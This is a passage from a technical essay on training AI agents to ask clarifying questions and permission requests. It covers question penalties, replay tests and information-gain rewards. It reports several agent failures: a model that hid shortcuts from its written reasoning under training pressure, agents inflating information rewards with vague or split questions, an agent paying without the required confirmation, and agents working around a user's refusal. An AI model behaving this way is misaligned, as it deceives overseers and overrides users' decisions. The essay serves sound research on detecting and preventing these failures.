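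|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 |

Asking didn't collapse at any of these penalties, probably in part because of how the team built the training data. For each point in a conversation, the data contained one record in which the agent asked and another in which it answered, each with its own score. Training therefore compared the two even when the agent would rarely have chosen to ask. The average of exactly 3.00 turns at both higher penalties may mean that the agent followed a fixed routine with every user.

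The agent trained with no penalty on questions (c = 0) scored 0.51, below the 0.57 of a baseline that corrected the user without asking anything. Conversations were shortest when the reward counted only the improvement after the user's next reply, with the average falling to 2.00 turns and quality to 0.60. If an agent stops asking questions, a designer may blame the question penalty when the cause is a reward that gives a question no credit for what happens later.

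An agent trained by Berant and colleagues also kept asking clarifying questions fairly often despite a penalty, especially when requests were ambiguous. They trained that single model on many different penalties, including zero. The tasks with no penalty may have kept questions in the training data, although the team didn't test this explanation.

The household robot from Ramrakhya and colleagues stopped asking questions. It received a reward of 10 for success and lost 0.01 for each time step, a thousandth of the reward for success. This penalty probably wasn't the main cause, because the robot never completed a task and so never received the reward of 10. When the team rewarded intermediate steps such as picking up the right cup, the robot asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed, although it received no reward for asking them.

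*Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) compared information-gathering agents trained with and without a penalty for stalled questioning. When stalling had no other consequence, the penalty made agents too cautious, and those trained without it did better on every measure. But when stalling ended the conversation, agents trained without the penalty never learned the task. A penalty therefore seems most useful when it signals a real consequence, such as the user giving up.

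The evidence that a small question penalty can end all asking under GRPO is still indirect. None of these experiments shows it happening, but the arithmetic implies that it can, and Che and colleagues observed the same kind of collapse with answering and abstaining.

### Penalties that hide a behavior

A penalty can also make a behavior harder to see without making it rarer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training pressure against shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where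 the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were open and 11 were silent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, about 80 would be open and 46 silent by the end. That would mean about 35 more silent shortcuts and only 9 fewer open ones.

Applying this to questions is an analogy, since Google measured shortcuts. An agent can't hide a question from the user, but it can hide the uncertainty behind it. Suppose an agent writes "I don't know which flight they want" in its reasoning and then asks. If the question is penalized, the agent might stop asking but still write that sentence. If the grader also reads the reasoning and treats expressions of doubt as a sign of needless asking, the agent may stop writing the sentence too. It would then book the 9:10 flight without expressing any doubt,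 although it still didn't know which flight the user wanted.

### Students who avoid hints

Researchers described similar failures in people long before anyone trained language models to ask questions. In *Toward Meta-cognitive Tutoring*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2006) studied students learning geometry with software. A student who was stuck could ask for a hint, and each further request brought a more specific one, until the last nearly gave the answer. Some students clicked straight through to the last hint without trying to understand the earlier ones, which the team called help abuse. Others kept guessing when they clearly needed a hint, which is help avoidance.

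The incentives are partly similar too. These programs usually count a hint request as an error when they estimate what a student knows, so students are penalized for asking even when it is sensible. The team's 57-rule model of good help-seeking accounts for how well the student knows the skill and what the student has just tried. The same request can therefore be right on an unfamiliar step and wrong on a familiar one, but a fixed penalty for each hint is the same in both cases.

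A later version of the software told students when they were misusing or avoiding hints. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) found that this improved how students asked for help, and that the improvement lasted into the following month, after the feedback had stopped. The comparison with agents has limits, because a tutor wants the student to learn, while a traveller using an agent only wants the right flight. A student who copies an answer from a hint hasn't done the learning the exercise was meant to produce.

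### Finding out why the agent is silent

The ask rate at each checkpoint shows when the agent stopped asking questions. The designer should measure it only on ambiguous tasks, since a falling rate on clear tasks is usually an improvement. The designer should also record the share of training groups that contain both an attempt where the agent asked a question and one where it didn't. That share shows how often training compares asking with guessing, and it can be close to zero well before the ask rate looks alarming.

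A free-question run then tests whether the penalty is responsible. It repeats part of training with the penalty at zero and everything else unchanged. It is worth starting one run from the silent checkpoint and another from the original model, because an agent that has stopped asking may stay silent after the penalty is gone. Forcing the agent to ask before it acts shows whether its questions help at all. These invented results are for three agents on ambiguous tasks:

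| Measurement | Penalty too high | Asking has collapsed | Replies don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate now | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Ask rate after free questions, from the silent checkpoint | 55% | 0% | 4% |
| Ask rate after free questions, from the original model | 70% | 72% | 5% |
| Success with questions off | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success with a forced question, silent checkpoint | 85% | 58% | 51% |

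The first agent still asks well and needs a smaller penalty. The agent whose asking has collapsed never learned to ask well, and it is too late to fix that by removing the penalty. It needs new examples of questions or a return to an earlier checkpoint. The agent in the last column gets useless replies, so its silence is reasonable, and the designer should check the simulated user before changing the reward.

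Poor replies from a simulated user can make an agent ask much less often. When *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent asked on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%. In eight conversations checked by hand, only one of the smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want. When the agent asked which period the user meant, for example, the model answered "Fiscal Year 2019", but the right reply was the first to the second quarter. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the right reply in all eight, and the agent trained with it asked on 85.6% of ambiguous requests.

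The designer can also check the agent's reasoning for gaps that it noticed but chose to fill with a guess. For example, the agent might write that there are two flights, that it doesn't know which one the user wants, and that it will book the 9:10. The designer can count how often this happens on ambiguous tasks at each checkpoint. If the count rises while the ask rate falls, that suggests the agent still notices gaps but has stopped asking about them.

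A gap between stated doubt and action doesn't prove that the penalty on questions caused it, though. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but they rarely used it to decide whether to answer or abstain, even when mistakes carried high penalties. Telling them to use it changed almost nothing. The designer therefore needs the same count for the original model.

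If the agent also stops expressing doubt in its reasoning, it may have become worse at spotting gaps, or it may have stopped writing about them. Running the same task several times can help show which has happened. An agent that books the 9:10 in 11 of 20 runs and the 17:40 in the other nine has no settled view of what the user wants, even if it expresses no doubt. An agent that books the 9:10 every time could still be wrong, so this check finds only some hidden guesses.

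### Warm starts

A warm start trains the model on worked examples of good questions before any reinforcement learning, so that its first questions already earn more reward than the penalty takes away. This doesn't always make the agent ask enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the agent still never asked after training on worked dialogues. Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot, trained on about 40,000 successful examples, asked only 80% as many questions as new tasks required. *AgentAsk* (2025), which adds questions to the messages between AI agents, also starts with imitation, but notes that imitation covers only situations in the logs and can't teach the agent when not to ask.

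The designer should therefore measure the ask rate after the warm start, using the same random sampling as in training. For at least half the groups to contain a question, the agent has to ask in about 13% of attempts with groups of five, or 8% with groups of eight. If the rate is lower, the designer can force a question in one attempt at each ambiguous task. This borrows the idea behind the paired records of Song and colleagues, but the training algorithm must account for the agent not having chosen to ask.

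Che and colleagues' analysis suggests another safeguard. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model weakens as an action becomes rare, and so does a bonus for varied output. A drift penalty computed in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, grows without limit as the action disappears, which in their analysis keeps the action above a minimum rate. This would help with questions only if the original model asked them.

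### Delayed penalties

The designer can also leave questions unpenalized at first and introduce the penalty once asking has become useful. At each checkpoint, the designer can compare the agent's success rate when it is forced to ask a question with its success rate when it cannot ask, and keep the penalty well below the difference. If forced questions add 5 percentage points to the success rate early in training and 40 later, the penalty might start at 0 and rise to 0.1.

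Luo and colleagues in effect delay their penalties until the second stage of training, when the agent holds its own conversations, because the expert dialogues in the first stage contain no bad questions to penalize. *AgentAsk* starts with feedback on individual questions and gradually increases the weight of feedback about the whole task. Neither paper shows how much the delay itself contributes.

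The poor results with free questions in *Ask or Answer* suggest that delaying the penalty too long also does harm. A delay doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying a small penalty once it is introduced, but leaving out the division by the standard deviation does. In the group of five failed attempts, the question that lost 0.01 would then score −0.008 instead of −2, and a penalty of 0.4 would score −0.32, so the size of the penalty would matter again.

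### Charging only for useless questions

A penalty can instead apply only to questions that repeat something or miss the point. This protects good questions but does little for an agent that is still learning to ask, because most of its questions are poor. If asking no questions scores 0, as in the HiL-Bench reward, such an agent still scores higher by not asking.

Ramrakhya and colleagues penalize questions over a set limit. This penalty is less harsh on agents early in training, because a few mistakes barely reduce their reward. They trained agents with limits ranging from the minimum number of questions a task requires to four above it. Agents with higher limits succeeded more often, but they also asked more questions for each one they needed.

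Useful questions also take up the user's time, which is a good argument for penalizing them too. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which evaluates agents that search for a particular object, penalizes every question according to its type, whether or not it helped. A failed search scores 0, and each question multiplies a successful search's score by a number below 1. If each question had a weight of 0.1, success after three questions would score about 0.74.

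Training on a score like this would have a useful side effect. A poor question in an attempt that fails anyway would not lower the reward, because the score is already 0, so GRPO would no longer discourage that question for scoring −2. Every question would still lower the reward on tasks the agent can complete without help. The agent could keep practising on the tasks where it needs help most, although it would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

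## Testing a question by taking its answer away

To penalize only useless questions, a designer first has to identify them. A counterfactual test can do this by running the same episode again with the answer removed or changed. Reading the questions isn't enough, because an agent that asks a well-worded one, such as "The 9:10 or the 17:40?", might have booked the right flight anyway or ignored the reply.

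### Running the episode again

The test starts from a logged episode in which the agent asked something:

1. Save the conversation, the files and the state of every tool as they were just before the question.
2. Restore that state, add the question and the user's real answer, and let the agent finish the task. Do this perhaps 20 times.
3. Restore the state again and do the same with a reply that contains no information, such as "I can't answer right now. Please carry on."
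4. Restore it once more and use a different but plausible answer. If the user said "the 17:40", the new answer is "the 9:10".
5. Compare the agent's actions and success rates, and subtract the cost of the question from the gain.

In step 3, the designer has to stop the agent from asking the same question again, or the agent will soon recover the missing answer. In step 4, the designer also has to change the simulated user's hidden wish, because a later reply might contradict the new answer if the wish stays the same.

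*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a similar method to test whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by changing one step. The software repeats every recorded action up to that step and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original one. Canale and Soulis subtract the second success rate from the first, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. Similarly, step 2 reruns the real answer because, if the designer picks logged episodes in which the agent asked and succeeded, some of those successes were luck.

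Canale and Soulis discarded failed runs if the agent succeeded in more than 20% of the retries. That filter makes sense when looking for repairs, but it would harm a test of questions because it would remove tasks that the agent can often do without an answer, and those are the tasks that reveal over-asking.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out that telling a simulated user to be vaguer, so that it gives only part of an answer, may also change its knowledge and goals. In that study, the simulated user writes a normal reply, and the software replaces some of the sentences with "[inaudible]" before passing the reply to the agent. The software doesn't show the simulated user which sentences it replaced. It can also restart the conversation from the point where it removed a detail.

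A coarser test reruns the whole episode. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* compared agents given the full task, agents given an incomplete task that they could ask about, and agents given the same incomplete task that couldn't ask. This comparison shows whether being able to ask helped, but not which question helped. The agent also received the entire original task whenever the judge accepted its question, so a precise question had no advantage over a broader accepted one.

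These invented results show how to read the full test. Each row is an average over many users. The fourth column gives the increase in 9:10 bookings, in percentage points, when the answer changes from "the 17:40" to "the 9:10". For the routine offer and the vague question, the test changes whatever the user said in reply.

| Question | Right flight, real answer | Right flight, no answer | Effect of changing the answer | Gain minus a cost of 0.1 |
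|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 98% | 50% | 96 points | +0.38 |
| Over-asking | 99% | 95% | 96 points | −0.06 |
| Redundant question | 98% | 97% | 85 points | −0.09 |
| Routine offer | 96% | 96% | 0 points | −0.10 |
| Vague question | 55% | 50% | 10 points | −0.05 |
| Good question, ignored answer | 51% | 50% | 2 points | −0.09 |

Over-asking and redundant questions look alike because the agent does well without the answer in both cases. The answer-from-context check can distinguish them. The agent in the last row asked the right question but didn't use the reply, so rewarding better questions won't help it.

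When an agent avoids asking for help, there is no question to test, so the designer has to add an answer instead of taking one away. If telling the agent "the 17:40" just before it books raises its success rate from 50% to 98%, the agent should have asked.

### What the answer is worth

Suppose a user asks for "the Friday flight", and there is a 70% chance they mean the 17:40 and a 30% chance they mean the 9:10. Without an answer from the user, the agent's best choice is the 17:40, which is right with probability 0.7. An answer raises that probability to 1, so it is worth 0.3, or 0.2 after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for asking.

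Testing this on a single user would give the wrong number. For a user who wants the 17:40, removing the answer changes nothing, so the question looks worthless. For a user who wants the 9:10, removing it turns a certain success into a certain failure, so the question looks worth 1. The changed answer in step 4 supplies the other user. The designer can then score the no-answer runs against both wishes and weight the results:

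0.7 × (1 − 1) + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3

The weights should reflect how often users actually want each flight. Weighting the two flights equally would put the value at 0.5.

Now suppose the user means either "the evening flight" (70%) or "the cheapest flight" (30%), and the 17:40 is both. The agent books the 17:40 whatever the user says, so the answer is worth 0, and asking for it loses 0.1. Yet the answer removes just as much uncertainty as before. The uncertainty in a 70:30 split is:

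−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

The answer reduces this uncertainty to zero in both examples, so the information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty, is 0.88 bits in each, even though the answer is worth 0.3 in one and nothing in the other.

It is more dangerous when a question yields little information but its answer matters a lot. If there is a 2% chance that the traveller's passport has expired, asking about it gains only 0.14 bits on average. But if wasting a nonrefundable fare loses 20 points, and the answer would prevent that loss, the question is worth 0.4 points. An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would first ask whether the traveller prefers the evening flight or the cheapest one.

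*CLAIM* (2026) chooses clarifying questions by information gain. Several models answer the user's query before and after a simulated reply to each question, the software groups answers with similar meanings, and the system picks the question that most reduces the spread of answers. Measuring uncertainty about the answers rather than about what the user meant avoids some worthless questions. For example, a question would gain nothing if every model recommended the 17:40 departure both before and after the reply. The measure doesn't account for the stakes, so a question about a seat preference can count for as much as one about an expired passport.

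Dong and colleagues' method does account for the stakes. Comparing its advance estimates with the results of the replays would show whether the agent misjudges what it needs to know.

### A cheaper test for every question

With 20 runs of each kind, the full test needs 60 continuations for one question, which is far too many to repeat for every question in training. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, doesn't continue the episode at all. It takes the conversation up to the user's reply and has a frozen model, which training doesn't update, calculate how probable the correct answer is with and without that reply:

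gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, about 1.44 bits.) The agent's question is included both with and without the reply, so its wording alone can't produce a gain.

CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, then multiplies it by 0.3, so each reply's reward falls between −0.15 and 0.6. The reply in the example gets 0.33. The method then standardizes these rewards across all the questions in a group of attempts, which largely cancels the 0.3. Because of this step, a helpful question can get a negative score if the other questions helped more. If a group contains only one question, its reward equals the mean and adds nothing, which is a drawback for an agent that rarely asks.

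In the 70:30 flight example, the reply gains 0.36 nats if the user wants the 17:40 and 1.20 if they want the 9:10. The average is 0.61 nats, or 0.88 bits, so this measure is a form of information gain. But it covers only what the reply reveals about the correct answer, so it can miss other things the user had in mind. In the evening-or-cheapest case, the reply would get almost no credit if the frozen model already assigned the 17:40 a high probability.

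A gain in log-probability depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so it can differ a lot from the reply's value to the agent. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.06 gains 1.10 nats, although the agent will almost certainly still fail. A reply that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 gains only 0.41 nats.

In the experiments on financial tables, the answer score (F1) on requests where the agent asked a question was 0.768 with the measure and 0.700 without it. These scores are only roughly comparable, because each agent chose when to ask and so they cover different requests. The effect was much larger in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Without the measure, that model asked about as often as with it, but its answers after a question scored close to zero.

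The team also tried letting the model in training score its own questions:

| Scoring model | F1, all requests | F1, after a question | Average reward, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.62, 0.78 |
| Model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 0.47, 0.53 |

The score of 0.607 is also well below the 0.744 the agent reached with no information measure, so a moving measure was worse than none. The paper's explanation is that the reward for the same question keeps changing as the model changes. That fits the results, but each figure comes from a single run.

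*CIGPO* (2026), which rewards agents for reading useful evidence, also uses a frozen model. It gives the same reason and adds that GRPO already keeps a frozen copy to limit drift and that freezing keeps the scores reproducible. But if the frozen model can't do the arithmetic even when it knows which year the user means, a question about the year will earn very little, even if the agent in training has learned to use the reply.

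### Scoring the user's goal

In June 2026, Deng and colleagues published a related measure that tracks the probability of the user's whole goal, written as a paragraph, and averages the change over the paragraph's tokens. In the sneaker exchange, the redundant confirmation lowered the average log-probability from −3.265 to −3.319, a reward of −0.054. The question about payment raised it from −3.265 to −2.615, a reward of 0.650. The agent earns zero if it asks nothing, so it does better to stay silent than to ask for a confirmation like that one.

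The goal contains everything the simulated user knows about the task, including details such as a name and postcode. A question can therefore earn a reward by drawing out a detail that has no effect on the agent's next step. The comparison also removes the question along with the reply, so an agent that correctly guesses a detail and writes it into its question could raise the score before the user replies.

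The team trained a small model to write questions for a separate agent. When the agent was Qwen3-8B, its average success rate on shop and airline tasks was 15.4% with no questions and 17.8% with the trained model's questions. The rate was 13.2% when the question writer was trained on an AI judge's opinion of its questions, and 12.8% when the reward was only the probability after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it.

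That last result is hard to interpret. All the candidate questions at a given point start from the same probability, so subtracting it can only change how asking compares with staying silent, not which question is best. Most of the difference also comes from 50 airline tasks, where a gap of 7 percentage points is fewer than four tasks. The evidence that the questions help is somewhat stronger. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task.

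Deng and colleagues did the scoring with the model being trained and still got an improvement, as did *InfoPO*, so a frozen model may not always be necessary.

| Method | What the score predicts | What the comparison removes | Scoring model | Needs a known answer or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The correct answer | The reply | Frozen | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | The user's whole goal | The question and the reply | In training | Yes |
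| *InfoPO* | The agent's next action | The reply | In training | No |

### InfoPO and the broad question

*InfoPO*, from March 2026, compares how probable the agent's next action was after the real reply with how probable it would have been if the reply had said "No information found." A designer can use this method even when nobody knows the right answer. But a reply that leads the agent to the wrong flight can earn as much reward as one that leads it to the right flight.

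The paper proves that the reward equals, on average, the information that the reply carries about the next action. But the proof compares the real reply with all the replies the user might have given, while the training compares it with the fixed placeholder. Suppose the agent always asks "Anything else?", the user always says "No, that's all", and the agent then books. The reply carries no information because it never varies. But if the placeholder "No information found." replaced that reply, the agent might well ask again. The booking would then be less probable, so the question would earn a reward.

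The team tested whether the placeholder's wording mattered. Four versions, including random tokens, gave average scores between 0.193 and 0.220. The average is therefore stable, but the ranking of individual questions could still change.

Broad questions are the obvious way to exploit this measure, since "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply that changes the agent's next action in many ways. The team compared such questions with targeted ones that asked for a particular detail, such as an order number. They did this for the full method and for a version without its gate, which reduces the weight of the information reward when the attempts in a group earn different task rewards:

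| Measurement | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, share of the top-scoring 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions, share of the top-scoring 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average score, targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average score, broad questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Lead of targeted questions at similar lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
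| Average turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions led broad ones by 0.156 overall and by 0.319 among turns of similar length, so long replies had evidently been helping the broad questions. Without the gate, broad questions led by 0.031 overall and by 0.055 at similar lengths. Length therefore can't explain their lead, and a designer who corrected only for length would have missed the problem.

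The gate's effect depends on its settings. When all five attempts earn the same task reward, the gate gives the information reward half its maximum weight. If one attempt succeeds and four fail, the weight falls to about 0.3 with the setting for UserGym, a collection of conversation tasks, and almost to zero with the setting for τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents.

### Where these tests can mislead

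CIGAsk and the measure from Deng and colleagues need a known answer or goal, which real users rarely supply in advance. The full replay is a little more flexible because it needs only a way to recognize success, such as running tests on code. None of these methods works well when users are still deciding what they want, because there is no fixed goal to score against.

A scoring model can also fail to use a fact in a long conversation and then reward the agent for asking about it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model its whole prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and made it worse in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help. So when a user repeats something already in the conversation, the repetition alone may raise the probability of the right answer. If the calendar includes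 "take the 17:40" but the scoring model fails to use it and gives that flight a probability of 0.5, a reply that raises the probability to 0.9 earns the agent 0.59 nats for a redundant question.

The designer can control for this by putting a copy of the calendar line where the reply would go. If the score rises by as much as it did with the user's reply, that reply added no new information. The answer-from-context check can also filter out such questions before they receive any reward.

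A reply that contains more than the agent asked for causes a different error. In one CIGAsk example, a table listed a company's operating loss carryforward for two years, and the user wanted the 2019 figure, 73,260. If the simulated user had included that number, almost any question would have looked excellent. The simulated user therefore has instructions to give no numbers from the table, answer only what the agent asked and stay under 20 words. When the agent asked, "Which period are you asking about?", the simulated user gave only the date, and the agent found the figure itself.

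*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) is stricter and gives its simulated user no access to the preferences the agent has to discover. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead audits what its simulated user gives away. In 667 answers to one trained assistant, the simulated user revealed an average of 1.06 hidden details per answer. The assistant asked specifically for 18% of the details and named the general topic for another 81%, so the simulated user volunteered only about 1%. The large share of general questions is a concern because a real user who hears "What about the seat?" may not think to say "aisle, near the front".

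Testing answers one at a time can give the wrong result when the answers depend on each other. In one of the planning tasks from Tang and colleagues, knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to an agent that has only the records. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, it can lose 0.141 by not knowing the limit, on a scale where an unworkable plan loses 1. The loss from not knowing the deadline for vehicle 1 instead falls from 0.353 with only the records to 0.007 with the other facts known. The question about the ride limit would therefore look useless if tested at the start of the conversation, and the question about the deadline would look nearly useless if tested at the end.

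A user may also settle the same point in two replies, such as "I'm in meetings until three" and "the 17:40". Removing either reply changes nothing, because the other still settles the point, but if both are removed, the agent has to guess. The designer should therefore remove the answers together as well as separately. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since four answers already have 16 combinations.

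The measured gain is noisy even for a single answer. With 20 runs of each kind, its standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points, so a gain of 30 points is only borderline evidence that the question helped. Canale and Soulis used five continuations for each of 62 failed runs and compared 13 models. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

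Pooling questions of the same type is usually better. Using 100 questions, with five runs of each kind, requires 1,500 continuations and gives the average gain a standard error of about 3 points. The probability-based measures need much less compute because they don't generate new text. Training took about 1.63 times as long with *InfoPO*.

### When the test becomes the reward

An agent rewarded for its score on a measure can learn to raise the score without asking better questions. In preliminary experiments, before Deng and colleagues made the simulated user stricter, the agent asked vague questions that earned high information rewards. A rising reward curve therefore can't show that the questions are improving.

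*InfoPO* tests training with the information reward alone. Removing the task reward lowered the average score across the benchmarks from 0.455 to 0.312 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.481 to 0.319 for Qwen3-4B. That left Qwen3-4B slightly below its score of 0.326 before any training.

An agent can also earn more reward by knowing less before it asks. Suppose the calendar says which flight to book. An agent that opens it books the right flight and earns 1. An agent that asks the user instead also books the right flight, but it earns extra because asking raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to nearly 1, a gain of 0.69 nats. At a weight of 0.3, and before any standardizing, that gain adds about 0.21 to the reward. A question penalty of 0.1 would be too small to make the agent open the calendar.

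Capping a reward can give an agent a new way to inflate it. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the gain is 4.5 nats, but CIGAsk caps it at 2. An agent that asks for the date and the time separately, with each reply providing half the gain, gets 2 for each question, or 4 in total. Without the cap, splitting the question would earn nothing extra, because the two gains would add up to the same 4.5.

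Some rewards favor splitting learning into stages even without a limit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares four ways of rewarding changes in an agent's beliefs, in an example where the agent can learn everything at once or learn strictly less in stages. Rewards based on reduced uncertainty or improved forecasts favor learning everything at once, while rewards based on how far the beliefs move can favor the stages.

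The lower limit matters too. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards increases in the model's belief in the right answer and ignores decreases, so that a temporary loss of confidence doesn't count against the agent. But an agent whose belief falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then recovers earns a reward for the recovery, even though it has learned nothing overall. The paper's separate efficiency term may discourage this. With CIGAsk's limit of −0.5, the same fall and recovery would lose 0.5 nats and then gain 0.69.

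A sensible approach is to train on the task reward together with an information reward that takes little compute, and to keep the full replay out of training. The replay should use a different simulated user and measure whether the agent completed the task. If the information reward keeps rising while the gain in the replays stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting that reward.

### Permission requests and the "no" branch

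A permission request needs a different replay, because its purpose is to let the user stop an action. The designer has to see what the agent does when the user says no, but logs seldom include refusals. At the 97% approval rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 200 logged requests would contain about six.

Information measures also work poorly for permission requests. If the scoring model already expects a yes with 97% probability, getting a yes adds only 0.03 nats of information. An agent rewarded for information gained would get almost nothing for most permission requests, and even a small penalty for asking could teach it to stop making them.

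A success rate can hide the problem. In one episode from Deng and colleagues, a traveller wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or of the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before anyone asked which. The price was within the budget, so the outcome looked right, but the rules had required the traveller's explicit confirmation. Removing the traveller's later answer would have changed nothing, since the agent had already acted.

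The replay should start only from requests that name a particular action. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember users' preferences, requires a request for approval to be tied to a specific action, so a general "shall I continue?" doesn't count. It also checks the execution log to confirm that the agent stopped before taking that action.

The designer then continues from the saved state with a yes, a no and no reply. After a no, the agent succeeds by not making the payment, so the usual check for a completed booking would score the correct behavior as a failure. The invented results below are for "Shall I pay $900 for the nonrefundable fare?" The last column assumes that 3% of users would refuse, an unwanted payment loses 20 points, and asking loses 0.1.

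| Agent | Pays after "yes" | Pays after "no" | Pays after no reply | Value of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the answer | 99% | 0% | 0% | +0.50 |
| Sometimes works around a refusal | 99% | 35% | 2% | +0.29 |
| Asks and pays regardless | 99% | 96% | 97% | −0.08 |

All three agents look the same in a log that contains only approvals. After a denial, the agent in the middle row may try another card or another website. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when they are denied. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around agents, warns that a bare "denied" leads to retries and workarounds, and recommends naming who or what refused and stating that the action did not happen. The designer should therefore run the "no" branch with both a bare refusal and one that includes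 these details. If the agent pays only after the bare refusal, the designer can rewrite that message, which is much less work than retraining the agent.

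## Setting the cost of a question and checking it with people

A counterfactual test measures how much an answer helped, but a question is worth asking only if that benefit exceeds the burden on the person who answers. Most methods for correcting how an agent asks questions also depend on the value assigned to this burden, c. A designer who sets c to 0.1 because it looks small could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

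### What the cost stands for

A user might take five seconds to read and answer "The 9:10 or the 17:40?" If the question interrupted something else, the user might need another 25 seconds to get back to it. On a scale where the right booking earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the question's cost, c, is those 30 seconds divided by the harm of a mistake, measured in the user's time. If a wrong booking takes five minutes to cancel and redo, c is 0.1. If the fare is nonrefundable and a mistake is as bad for the user as losing 50 minutes, c is 0.01.

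Delay is a separate drawback of asking. A user in a meeting may take an hour to reply, which does no harm if the agent has other work to do but a lot if it is booking a trip and the fare goes up. The user may also be overseeing ten other agents, and each question then delays replies to the others.

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and call modeling people's mental effort a major open problem. A constant penalty is a reasonable start, although the fifth question in a row probably bothers people more than the first.

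### Searching, asking and withdrawing

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, separates these costs in a mathematical model. Each agent's task lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search finds the fact first, the agent withdraws its question.

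The model has four costs: one for each period a task stays unfinished, one for each search, one for notifying the person, and one for the person's answer. The goal is to minimize the total.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact at all. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search then has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search succeeds 30% of the time, but after five failures the next has only a 2% chance. An agent with no other work left should therefore search until it reaches a certain number of failures, and then ask. In the paper's example, a search costs 0.1, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the person is free half the time. The agent should ask:

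- at once if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less
- after one failed search if it costs 3
- after three if it costs 8
- after six if it costs 60

Once the agent has asked, it has already incurred the cost of notifying the person, so a different cutoff applies. While the person is busy, another search is worthwhile if:

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay ÷ chance the person is free) > cost of a search

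Here the bracket equals 3, so the agent keeps searching until five searches have failed.

In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent does that work, whereas searching takes time away from it.

The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. In a second example, the agent has one period of other work, a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, and the chance that they do is 50%. Notifying the person now costs 1, and the other costs are unchanged. If asking means giving up the search, the agent should search first. If it can withdraw the question, it should ask immediately. The average costs break down as follows:

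| Cost | Agent can't withdraw | Agent can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Searching | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Notifying the person | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The person's answers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost falls, so the paper warns against judging agents solely by how rarely they ask. An agent that asks less may be spending longer on failed searches while its task remains unfinished.

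The saving in this example is small, though, and disappears if notifying the person costs 1.1 instead of 1. The person's share of the cost also rises from 1.00 to 1.75. An employee who is interrupted might disagree with an employer who benefits from the faster work, and combining their costs hides that disagreement.

### When agents share one person

Suppose two agents can't continue until the same person answers their questions, and each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. If the person is free half the time, whichever agent goes second waits two extra periods on average. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the extra wait falls on the less urgent task and adds 2 to the total cost. The paper calculates this extra cost for every pair of tasks and uses the sum to decide which agents should search, work or ask.

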